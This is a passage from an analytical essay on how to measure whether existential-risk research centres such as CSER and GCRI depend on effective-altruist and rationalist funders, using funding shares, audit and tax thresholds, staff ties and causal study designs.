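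Four effective altruists who gave equal amounts would also produce an effective number of 4, so this measure can't replace the linked share. The field's main funders share advisers and often support the same groups, so it makes sense to calculate the effective number twice, once with each donor counted separately and once with all linked donors counted as one.

### CSER's score and the gifts that change it

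CSER's linked share is about 5% if only the recorded grants are counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $235,000 for CSER itself, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave about $4.35 million. Each row of the table adds one item to the row above it.

| Grants included | Linked money | Total | Linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's three grants to CSER and Templeton's two | $235,000 | $4.59 million | 5% |
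| The fund's two grants to the collaboration with the Berkeley charity | $292,000 | $4.64 million | 6% |
| The Future of Life Institute's $1 million | $1.29 million | $5.64 million | 23% |
| Half of the 2015 grant to CSER and Oxford | $2.04 million | $6.39 million | 32% |

A researcher who stopped at the second row would wrongly conclude that linked money hardly mattered to CSER. The $1 million is easy to miss because it appears on a separate page from Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*, which covers only some of that year's awards and has sixteen project descriptions, none about CSER. The last row is partly a guess, since it assumes that the 2015 grant was worth $1.5 million and that the two institutes split it equally.

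The third row also assumes that money from Vitalik Buterin, who was probably the original donor of the $1 million, is linked. If it isn't, the gift increases CSER's total funding but not its linked funding, so the linked share falls by one percentage point, to 5%, instead of rising by 17 points.

The Future of Life Institute's gift made CSER more independent as measured by the effective number of funders, but less independent as measured by the linked share. In the first row, Templeton's 95% share makes the effective number 1.1. Adding the Institute as a separate donor raises it to 1.6, because the gift reduced CSER's reliance on Templeton.

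Other gifts are missing altogether, including the unnamed donor's grant for up to four research posts. A researcher can still calculate a range for the linked share. If L is the known linked money, T the known total and M the missing money, the share is at least L ÷ (T + M), if none of the missing money is linked, and at most (L + M) ÷ (T + M), if all of it is. Four posts for several years could easily have cost $1 million. Adding that sum to the third row gives a range from 19% to 35%.

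The result also depends on which groups count as part of CSER. If CSER includes the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which it launched, the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million (about $15 million at the time) reduces the share from 23% to 6%. If it instead includes David Krueger's research group and the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which both received Tallinn's money at Cambridge, the share rises to 37%. The researcher should decide which groups to include before calculating anything, to avoid the temptation to choose those that give the expected answer.

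Both formulas count every dollar equally, so Tallinn's seed gift of about $100,000 would add only one percentage point to the last row, even though it paid the manager who applied for later grants.

### GCRI's score

Linked donors supplied 36% of GCRI's recorded grant money from 2011 to 2024 if Gordon Irlam doesn't count as linked, and 86% if he does. GCRI's effective number of funders is 2.9 when every donor is counted separately. Merging the linked donors lowers it to 2.5 if Irlam is left out of the merged group and 1.3 if he is included. So GCRI had a wider spread of funders than CSER but took a larger share of its money from linked ones.

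These figures come mainly from Baum's list of major grants, so GCRI's true income was probably higher. If the list leaves out $300,000, or about nine months' spending at the 2021 rate, the linked share would be between 31% and 44% if Irlam is not counted as a linked donor, and between 75% and 88% if he is. Irlam's classification therefore affects the share more than the missing gifts would.

Recorded grants from Irlam and Tallinn could have covered GCRI's 2021 budget of about $400,000. Irlam gave $200,000 for that year's work. Tallinn had given $209,000 for general support in the second half of 2020, though GCRI may have spent some of it in other years.

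GCRI has at least made its donors easy to trace. Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* names Tallinn and Jed McCaleb separately. If Baum had thanked only the Survival and Flourishing Fund, readers would have counted one funder instead of two.

### Thresholds from tax law and auditing

Tax law and the audit profession both set limits on financial dependence, and one of these limits might be used to decide how much linked money is too much for an institution to count as independent.

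In the United States, the public support test separates public charities from private foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains that public charities have a range of supporters, while private foundations get most of their money from one or a few sources. The test has two versions, both measured over five years, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. Under one version, a charity generally needs at least a third of its support from the public. If it gets less than a third but more than 10%, it can still qualify by showing the IRS that it is publicly supported in character.

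The other version suits charities that earn fees. More than a third of their support must come from contributions, membership fees and income from their charitable activities, and no more than a third from investments.

Government grants count as public support, so GCRI would easily have passed the public support test in its early years, since the Department of Homeland Security supplied 51% of its recorded funding up to 2016. Neither GCRI nor CSER takes the test itself, because GCRI receives its money through a larger charity and CSER is part of a British university.

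The public support test is a poor guide to linked money because it measures how widely a charity's funding is spread, regardless of what the donors believe. A charity with thousands of small donors could pass even if all of them were effective altruists and its linked share was therefore 100%, while a centre that depended on a single arms-control donor could fail with a linked share of zero. Regranting makes the test even less useful, because measuring linked money requires tracing it to the original donor. The test counts contributions that reach a charity indirectly through other publicly supported organisations as public support, according to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a legal guide for charities.

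Auditors have a stricter rule because the companies they check also pay them. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) set the present limits in *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021). They are strictest for clients in which the public has a special interest, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. If one of these clients supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it gives its opinion. After five such years, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public interest in its staying, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outsider reviews each later audit.

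For other clients the limit is 30% for five years in a row, after which the firm must consider an outside review but need not resign. *Fees charged to audit clients* describes the same limits in the 2025 code of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). A new edition took effect in July 2026 and may differ in its details.

The 15% rule would give odd results for CSER. It would flag Templeton, an outside funder, at 95%, but not Tallinn, at 6%. Linked money would also exceed the limit if the Future of Life Institute's gift were included, provided Buterin's money counts as linked.

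The fee limit for auditors doesn't transfer well because it addresses a different risk. An auditor judges the client who pays and might go easy on it for fear of losing the fee, whereas CSER doesn't judge Templeton. A fee limit also wouldn't show what a researcher believed before any money arrived. Bostrom's own institute got more than 80% of its money from industry and academic funders in 2014, so it would have met a 15% limit on linked money or come close.

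The IESBA code is more useful where it identifies a threat to independence when one client supplies a large part of the revenue of a single partner or office, even if the firm as a whole hardly depends on that client. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million was 18% of CSER's recorded money in the third row of the table, but it paid for the director's entire post. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in one year came to about 2.5% of RAND's revenue and 40% of the contributions it received. It is therefore better to calculate the linked share for the team that did the work than for the whole institution.

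IESBA accepts that an audit firm may have a good reason to keep a client if no other suitable firm could take over the audit. Existential-risk research has a similar shortage, but of funders. A strict limit on any one donor's share might force a small institute to refuse money it couldn't replace, and the institute might then close without becoming any more independent. Disclosure would do less harm. Audit firms must make sure the public can find out when a public-interest client has provided more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years, and a research centre could likewise publish its largest donor's share.

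### Governance and staff

CSER and GCRI have few formal governance ties, because Cambridge appoints CSER's academic staff and GCRI's founders led it from the start.

Counting votes would miss the influence a funder can have without one. The Future of Life Institute paid for CSER's director, but nothing in its account suggests that it had a vote on the appointment. The measure can also overstate influence, since a well-known adviser may never read a paper or attend a meeting.

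Public databases can help find such ties, but their entries need checking. LittleSis, which tracks connections among powerful people and organisations, lists Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSER together. It attributes the fund's grants to Tallinn, Buterin and Craig Falls, but the fund's own list of sources includes neither Buterin nor Falls. The entry may include Buterin's money that passed through the Future of Life Institute, or a gift missing from the fund's list.

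An institution's score for staff ties depends on how a tie is defined. For GCRI, which had five people in 2021, the score can range from 0% to 60% on the same facts. None of the five is known to have come from a job at a linked organisation, so counting only previous jobs gives 0%. Including Barrett's second job at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative raises the score to 20%. GCRI also reported that McKenna Fitzgerald mentored people through Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship, a scheme with roots in effective altruism. Including that raises the score to 40%, and including Baum's talks to effective-altruist groups raises it to 60%.

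The higher figures include ties that formed after linked money arrived. A researcher who wants to know who influenced GCRI should count only ties from before each person joined. Later ties are useful for finding out whether the institute was moving closer to the two communities.

Today GCRI's staff score could only be 0% or 100%, because Baum is the only person left. He is also a research affiliate of CSER, so counting affiliates would put him on both institutions' lists.

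CSER's staff lists also have problems. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists academics and managers together and describes a project as current, although Templeton World Charity Foundation records it as ending in 2018. One listed manager, Haydn Belfield, received $16,000 of Tallinn's money in 2024 as a scholarship top-up. Grants like this go to a person, so they don't appear in the institution's accounts even if the person still works there.

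### Ideas

Independence of ideas matters most for the founder-effect hypothesis, because the founders could have influenced researchers without paying or employing them. It is also the hardest kind to measure. Campos and Schiff describe a "strong intellectual entanglement" with transhumanism, rationalism and utilitarianism across the donors and organisations around AI risk, but such entanglement is easier to see in a whole sector than in a single institute.

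Counting how often an institute's papers cite Bostrom or Yudkowsky is easy, but a citation may show either that a paper's ideas came from them or only that their work is relevant to its topic. Someone who studies volcanoes might cite Bostrom once for a definition, because reviewers expect it, and take nothing else from him. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom at length to disagree with him.

GCRI's work has the same complication. In 2021 Owe and Baum criticised the idea of "human-compatible AI" for leaving out animals and the rest of nature. The year before, Tallinn had given $779,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in the same funding round in which GCRI received $209,000. A paper that criticises an idea normally has to cite it, so a simple citation count would record GCRI's disagreement as a tie. The count would also miss researchers who picked up an argument from a friend or a podcast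 and cite nobody.

A better method would be to read the papers and record whether each citation adopts a definition, relies on an argument, disputes it or only mentions it. Two people could do this separately, without knowing where each paper's writer worked, and then compare results. The work would be slow but manageable for a small institute. Baum's list, for example, has 74 research publications from 2011 to 2024.

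Even careful reading can't always establish where a belief came from, but unusual details can help. Scholars who compare old manuscripts pay most attention to shared mistakes, because scribes who make the same strange error, unlike those who agree on the right word, were probably copying from a common source. Anyone might come to think that powerful machines could be dangerous, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning about machines with badly chosen purposes in 1960. But the "technological maturity" in Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe is unusual, so an institute that adopts it probably got it from Bostrom, directly or at second hand.

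Terms like "alignment" become weaker evidence of intellectual descent from the founders as they spread. The word once suggested that a writer had read the founders' work, but a writer today may know it only from the news. Descent also doesn't imply undue influence, since a person can take an argument from Bostrom, check it thoroughly and accept it because it is sound.

### Why one score is misleading

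Combining the five kinds into one score would require weights, and the choice of weights can determine which institution scores higher. For example, if only founding and money are scored, each from 0 (no link) to 1, CSER gets 1 for founding and 0.05 for money, based on its recorded grants. GCRI gets 0 for founding if its first donor wasn't linked, and 0.36 for money if Irlam wasn't linked.

With equal weights, CSER averages 0.53 and GCRI 0.18, so CSER looks much more closely tied to the two communities. If money gets 90% of the weight, CSER falls to 0.15 and GCRI rises to 0.32. GCRI scores higher than CSER once money gets more than about 77% of the weight, or about 55% if Irlam's gifts count as linked.

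The right weights depend on how the founder effect is supposed to work, so no statistical method can choose them. Researchers who think it works through grants should give money the most weight, while those who think it works through early ideas should look at founding and publications, and may not need to know who paid the salaries. Publishing the five results separately lets both groups use the same data. It also shows which results are only guesses, which an average would hide.

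### Why independence needs a date

GCRI's linked share was 28% for 2011 to 2016. For 2018 to 2022, it was 35% if Irlam is not counted as a linked donor and 100% if he is, because every recorded grant in those years came from him or from a linked donor. The 36% figure for the whole period doesn't describe GCRI's funding either when it wrote about nuclear winter or when it wrote about AI.

An institution can also become more independent, as CSER did when it received money from Templeton in 2015 and again when Carl Feinberg endowed a professorship. CSER's founding score will always be three out of three, but founding ties probably matter less once the first manager has left and people with other backgrounds have taken over.

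Tax law treats financial independence as temporary. Under the rules in the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes the public support test, measured over the five years ending with the current one, keeps its status for that year and the next. It then has to pass again. A rolling five-year period would suit research institutes too, because one large grant can distort a single year, but it would be slow to show a sudden change. Open Philanthropy's large gifts to RAND began in April 2023, so a five-year average ending that September would mostly have reflected the years before them.

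A percentage should also be reported with the dollar amount. GCRI's only recorded grant for 2023 and 2024 was $53,000 from Tallinn, so its linked share for those two years was 100%. In 2020 the share was lower, but Tallinn gave it far more money.

The relevant funding is what the institution had when its researchers did the work, which may be well before they published it. GCRI usually takes a year or two to publish, so a 2021 paper should be matched with funding from 2019 and 2020, and a 2023 paper may have depended more on a grant that had already ended than on GCRI's funders at the time of publication.

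## What a comparison of institutions can show

Comparing centres by origin can set limits on the size of the founder effect, but it usually can't give a single figure. That figure depends on how much priority the outside centres would have given AI risk without linked funding, which nobody can observe.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher finds 20 research centres (the numbers in this example are invented). Ten have the lineage, and eight of those rank AI first among existential risks. Six of the ten with other origins do the same. The gap is 20 percentage points, so origin seems to matter only a little. The researcher then looks up who funded the centres with other origins.

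| Invented centres | Number | Rank AI first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Outside, with linked money | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Outside, without linked money | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Leaving out the five outside centres with linked funding widens the gap from 20 points to 60 (80% against 20%). The 60-point gap is right if the money changed their rankings and only one of the five would have put AI first without it. If funders chose the five because they already put AI first, the 20-point gap is right, and leaving them out removes five of the six outside centres that reached that view independently.

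The money may also have changed the rankings of only some of the five centres. Each centre that changed its ranking because of the money adds 10 points to the gap, so the gap is 20 points if none did and 70 if all five did, assuming that linked money never makes a centre rank AI lower. The researcher can defend this range without knowing why the funders gave, so it is a better result to report than either 20 or 60. Records from individual centres can then narrow the range. If old reports show that two of the five ranked AI first before they applied for any grant, the upper limit falls to 50.

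Twenty centres are also too few for a reliable comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of a result at least this unusual if origin made no difference. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.63 for eight out of ten against six out of ten, and about 0.09 without the five funded centres. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, so neither difference is statistically significant. The lower p-value also doesn't show that excluding the five was correct, because the test only accounts for chance.

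A change at a single centre, such as a new director, could change the conclusion. One of the five unfunded outsiders ranked AI first. If none had, the p-value would be 0.007, and if two had, it would be 0.25.

A researcher would need about 80 centres in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 60%. The world probably has fewer than 160 centres that compare AI with other existential risks, so a high p-value is very weak evidence that founders don't matter. The centres also share people, such as Baum, so 20 centres provide fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

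### When to adjust for funding

Adjusting for funding means comparing only centres with similar funding. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, can help a researcher decide whether to adjust.

| Diagram | What happens | Adjust for funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage ← Donor → AI's rank | A donor picks a centre's founders and separately pays for AI work | Yes |
| Lineage → Linked money → AI's rank | Founders attract money, which pays for AI work | No, if the aim is to measure the founders' whole effect |
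| Lineage → Linked money ← Early interest in AI → AI's rank | Funders back centres whose founders they know and centres that already study AI | No, because adjusting creates a false link |

In the first diagram the donor is a confounder, in the second the money is a mediator, and in the third linked money is a collider, meaning that two arrows meet at it. A lineage centre can get money through its founders' friends even if it has little interest in AI, but an outside centre needs a strong interest to attract the same funders. Among funded centres, the outside ones will therefore tend to be more interested in AI than the lineage centres, even if lineage itself increases a centre's interest.

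Suppose that all ten lineage centres in the invented example also have linked money. A researcher who compares only funded centres will then find that 80% of lineage centres rank AI first, against 100% of the others, and conclude that lineage makes a centre 20 points less likely to do so. So the same 20 centres can give a gap of −20, 20 or 60 points. If the third diagram is correct, the right answer is the unadjusted gap of 20 points.

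Real centres rarely fit one diagram, because funding is both an effect of earlier interest in AI and a cause of later work on it. GCRI's early interest helped it win a grant in 2015, the grant paid for more work on AI, and that work helped to attract Gordon Irlam. A realistic diagram would need a separate entry for each year, and adjusting for a centre's total funding mixes the effect with the cause.

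### Which came first, the work or the grant

Comparing the dates of each centre's first AI work and first linked grant can help separate cause from effect, since a grant can't have caused earlier work unless the centre was hoping for the grant. In two cases, the order suggests that funders selected centres that were already working on AI. GCRI's Baum published on AI four years before any of the three main donors gave the institute money, and the Millennium Project was studying artificial general intelligence two years before Tallinn's small award.

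The result depends on what counts as a centre's first work on AI. RAND helped to write an AI program in the 1950s, but it developed most of its work on catastrophic risk from AI after Matheny arrived and Open Philanthropy's gifts began. A single early paper is weak evidence that a centre gave AI priority, so a better marker might be the first year in which most of its publications were about AI. By that measure, GCRI's date would probably be 2017 instead of 2011, which puts it after the centre's first linked grant and makes GCRI evidence for the influence of money.

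After Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, any institute could start writing about AI in the hope of a grant, even before applying for one. Work from before 2015 is therefore better evidence of an institute's own interest in AI.

This design needs publication lists, which most centres provide, and grant dates, which are harder to get. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) notes that details of US federal grants are public but philanthropy has no comparable transparency. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its grants by round, starting in 2019, without payment dates. A round takes six to eight months, and most applicants receive a speculation grant before it ends. A centre may therefore have received its first linked money well before the date a researcher would infer from the list.

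### Larger grants and larger changes

If funding changes a centre's priorities, more funding should change them more. To test this, a researcher needs to know each centre's grants and the share of its work devoted to AI, year by year. GCRI comes closest to having such a record, and its AI publications rose and fell a year or two after its funding for AI did. Few other centres have a published list of grants that can be matched so easily with their work.

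A rough version of this comparison is possible for the whole field. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analysed papers that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", starting from 3,437 documents in an open database. The field grew from about 10 papers in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Around a quarter of each year's papers were about AI, and each subject's share stayed fairly similar after 2010. Over those years, Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI safety rose from nothing to about $330 million. If that money had shifted the field's papers towards AI, AI's share should have grown.

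This is weak evidence that money had no effect, because a technical paper on AI safety can easily contain neither search term, and much of the money went to technical work and training. Jehn and colleagues didn't set out to test the effect of funding, and Open Philanthropy paid for their study. They think the focus on AI probably comes from the field's history. Their data are public, so another researcher could add each paper's funders. But the database records authors' universities, not their institutes, so CSER's papers appear only as Cambridge's.

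Another difficulty is that funders give larger grants to centres that plan to do more on AI. A grant's size may then reflect the centre's plans, so the researcher needs grants whose size varied for some other reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund might provide these, because it changes its reviewers each year and says the outcome of a round "varies based on who reviews it". The fund reports that GCRI's entire $53,000 in 2024 came from the three reviewers in the Freedom Track, and that the other nine recommended nothing for GCRI. With three different people in that track, GCRI might have received nothing for the same application.

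Economists use this kind of luck when courts assign defendants at random to strict or lenient judges. But the fund's organisers choose its reviewers, perhaps to suit what Tallinn wants to fund that year, rather than drawing them at random. Only six of the twelve reviewers in 2024 agreed to make their names public.

Grants from outside the two communities can be used as a further check. In 2013 Carl Shulman, a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, said that the institute's academic grants often required that "work be moved in the direction of funders' interests", according to notes quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014). Outside money may therefore have pulled the institute away from its founder's priorities. If a centre's share of work on AI rises with money from linked funders and falls with other money, the funders' wishes probably matter,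 but if it rises whoever pays, the centre is more likely to be following its own interests.

### The collapse of FTX

A sudden loss of money is a better test than a planned cut. When Tallinn's fund gave ALLFED much less in 2024, the growing importance of AI may have caused both the cut and any change in ALLFED's plans. FTX, however, went bankrupt in November 2022 for reasons unconnected with what its grantees studied. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports on the shock to the non-profit organisations hurt by the collapse.

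FTX's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, by the middle of the year. A researcher could compare centres that lost this money with similar centres that never had any. The second group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and drew attention to AI everywhere. Suppose AI's share of the work rose from 30% to 40% at centres that had lost FTX money and from 30% to 50% at the others. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the loss held AI's share down by 10 points, even though a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would suggest that it led to more work on AI.

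Losing FTX money could have moved a centre towards AI or away from it. Only about $20 million of the Future Fund's $132 million went to AI, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes. A centre that lost a biosecurity grant might have turned to AI because the remaining funders preferred it. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for applications after the collapse. It also reported that if it had only about $100,000 to spend in six months, some of its managers and advisers would oppose any grant for biosecurity. So when money is short, funders may cut grants for other risks before grants for AI. A study would therefore need to separate centres by what their FTX grants were for.

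Other funders' reactions also complicate the comparison. Open Philanthropy paused most of its longtermist funding, apart from urgent requests and existing commitments, according to its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. FTX's collapse therefore affected even centres without FTX money. Open Philanthropy was also willing to consider FTX grantees who worked in its own focus areas, and it later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. Some of those who lost linked money thus replaced it with other linked money, which would make the effect of the loss look smaller than it was.

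The Future Fund published many of its grants, so a researcher can identify many of the centres. It is harder to find out how much each had received before the bankruptcy and how much it lost, which may require asking the grantees. Publication delays are another obstacle, because Jehn and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, too early to include all the work that began after the collapse. Topics can change faster than that, however. They found more papers on pandemics in 2020, during Covid, than in the year before, while every other subject stayed level or declined.

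### Applicants who narrowly missed

Some funders score applications and pay for those above a threshold. Applicants just above the threshold should be very similar to those just below, so if the two groups' later work differs, the money is probably the reason. The Long-Term Future Fund works roughly this way. A manager scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the application succeeds if the average is high enough. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and supported 263 of them, with an average grant of $34,600.

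The threshold has also moved, which allows a second comparison. It was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9. An application with an average score of 2.7 would have won a grant in June 2023 but been rejected two months later. The fund thought applications had improved over the year, but a researcher could still compare people with the same score who applied before and after the change.

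One weakness of this design is that the managers know the threshold and mostly score an application by how likely it seems to reach it. A manager who likes an applicant can raise the score above the threshold, so applicants just above and just below it may differ in more than luck. Another weakness is that the Long-Term Future Fund specialises in new projects, and many of its grants pay one person for a few months. Its scores could help to show whether a grant keeps a young researcher working on AI, but not whether grants changed the priorities of an institute like CSER.

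Outsiders can't currently use the scores. *The grant decision boundary*, from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a request for $105,000 to improve the screening of DNA orders. But it fictionalises them and doesn't indicate which succeeded, which protects the applicants. A researcher would need the fund's permission to see the real scores in confidence.

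The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports more institutes, but it has no single threshold and doesn't list the applicants it turns down. Most of those applicants have linked money too. According to the fund, over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. These advances can be large. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University got a $480,000 advance, although the full round then recommended only $32,000 for it. A comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants would therefore often be between applicants with more linked money and applicants with less.

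The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't follow what recipients do after a grant, so a researcher would have to collect that information too. But it lets reviewers share their own evaluations if they protect applicants' privacy and other reviewers' anonymity, so asking them may be the easiest way to get some of the data.

A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because the winners and losers would differ only by chance. FTX's Future Fund did something a little like this when it partly randomised which of its outside advisers got a budget to give away and which could only recommend grants. Comparing the two groups could have shown how the two kinds of adviser differ, but the fund didn't assign money to research centres at random, and it lasted less than nine months.

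### A sample chosen in advance

A researcher who picks centres today may favour those that support one side, even unintentionally, and will tend to miss any that have closed. Starting from an old list avoids both problems. In February 2014, a year before it began to fund AI safety, Open Philanthropy listed seven organisations working on global catastrophic risks in general. They were small, and the two largest, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1.1 million. The list came mainly from conversations with Shulman and Baum.

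| Organisation | Who named it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Both | Founded by Bostrom |
| CSER | Both | Mixed |
| GCRI | Both | Outside |
| MIRI | Shulman | Founded by Yudkowsky |
| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | Shulman | Co-founded by Bostrom |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Baum | Needs research |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Baum | Outside |

Even this early list depended on whom Open Philanthropy asked. Shulman worked at Bostrom's institute, and the two organisations that only he named were founded or co-founded by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Baum added the Global Challenges Foundation and the Lifeboat Foundation. If Open Philanthropy had talked only to Shulman, GCRI would have been the only clear outsider on the list.

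Seven organisations are far too few for a statistical test. Even if all three with clear ties to the founders ranked AI first and neither of the two clear outsiders did, the p-value would be 0.10. The list is more useful for tracking each organisation from 2014, when GCRI had no money from the three main donors and the Global Challenges Foundation had not yet published its report with a researcher from Bostrom's institute. A researcher could record how each organisation ranked AI in 2014 and every few years after that, including the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024.

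The list also leaves out organisations that specialise in one danger. Searching for papers that use the field's own terms has a similar drawback. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 and helped to make "global catastrophic risk" known in 2008, but specialists in nuclear war already had their own field and little need for either term. Jehn and colleagues found no separate group of papers on nuclear war, although people have studied it for about as long as climate change. They also cite Boyd and Wilson's count of mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library, 69% of which were about nuclear war. A sample limited to people who use the founders' terms therefore leans towards AI. Adding bodies such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists would correct some of this, as long as the researcher chose them before looking at how they rank AI.

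Researchers should also decide in advance how to measure AI's rank. ALLFED, for example, studies food, but its co-founder thinks AI safety should get more money in total. It would count against the founder-effect hypothesis in a study of publications and for it in a survey of founders.
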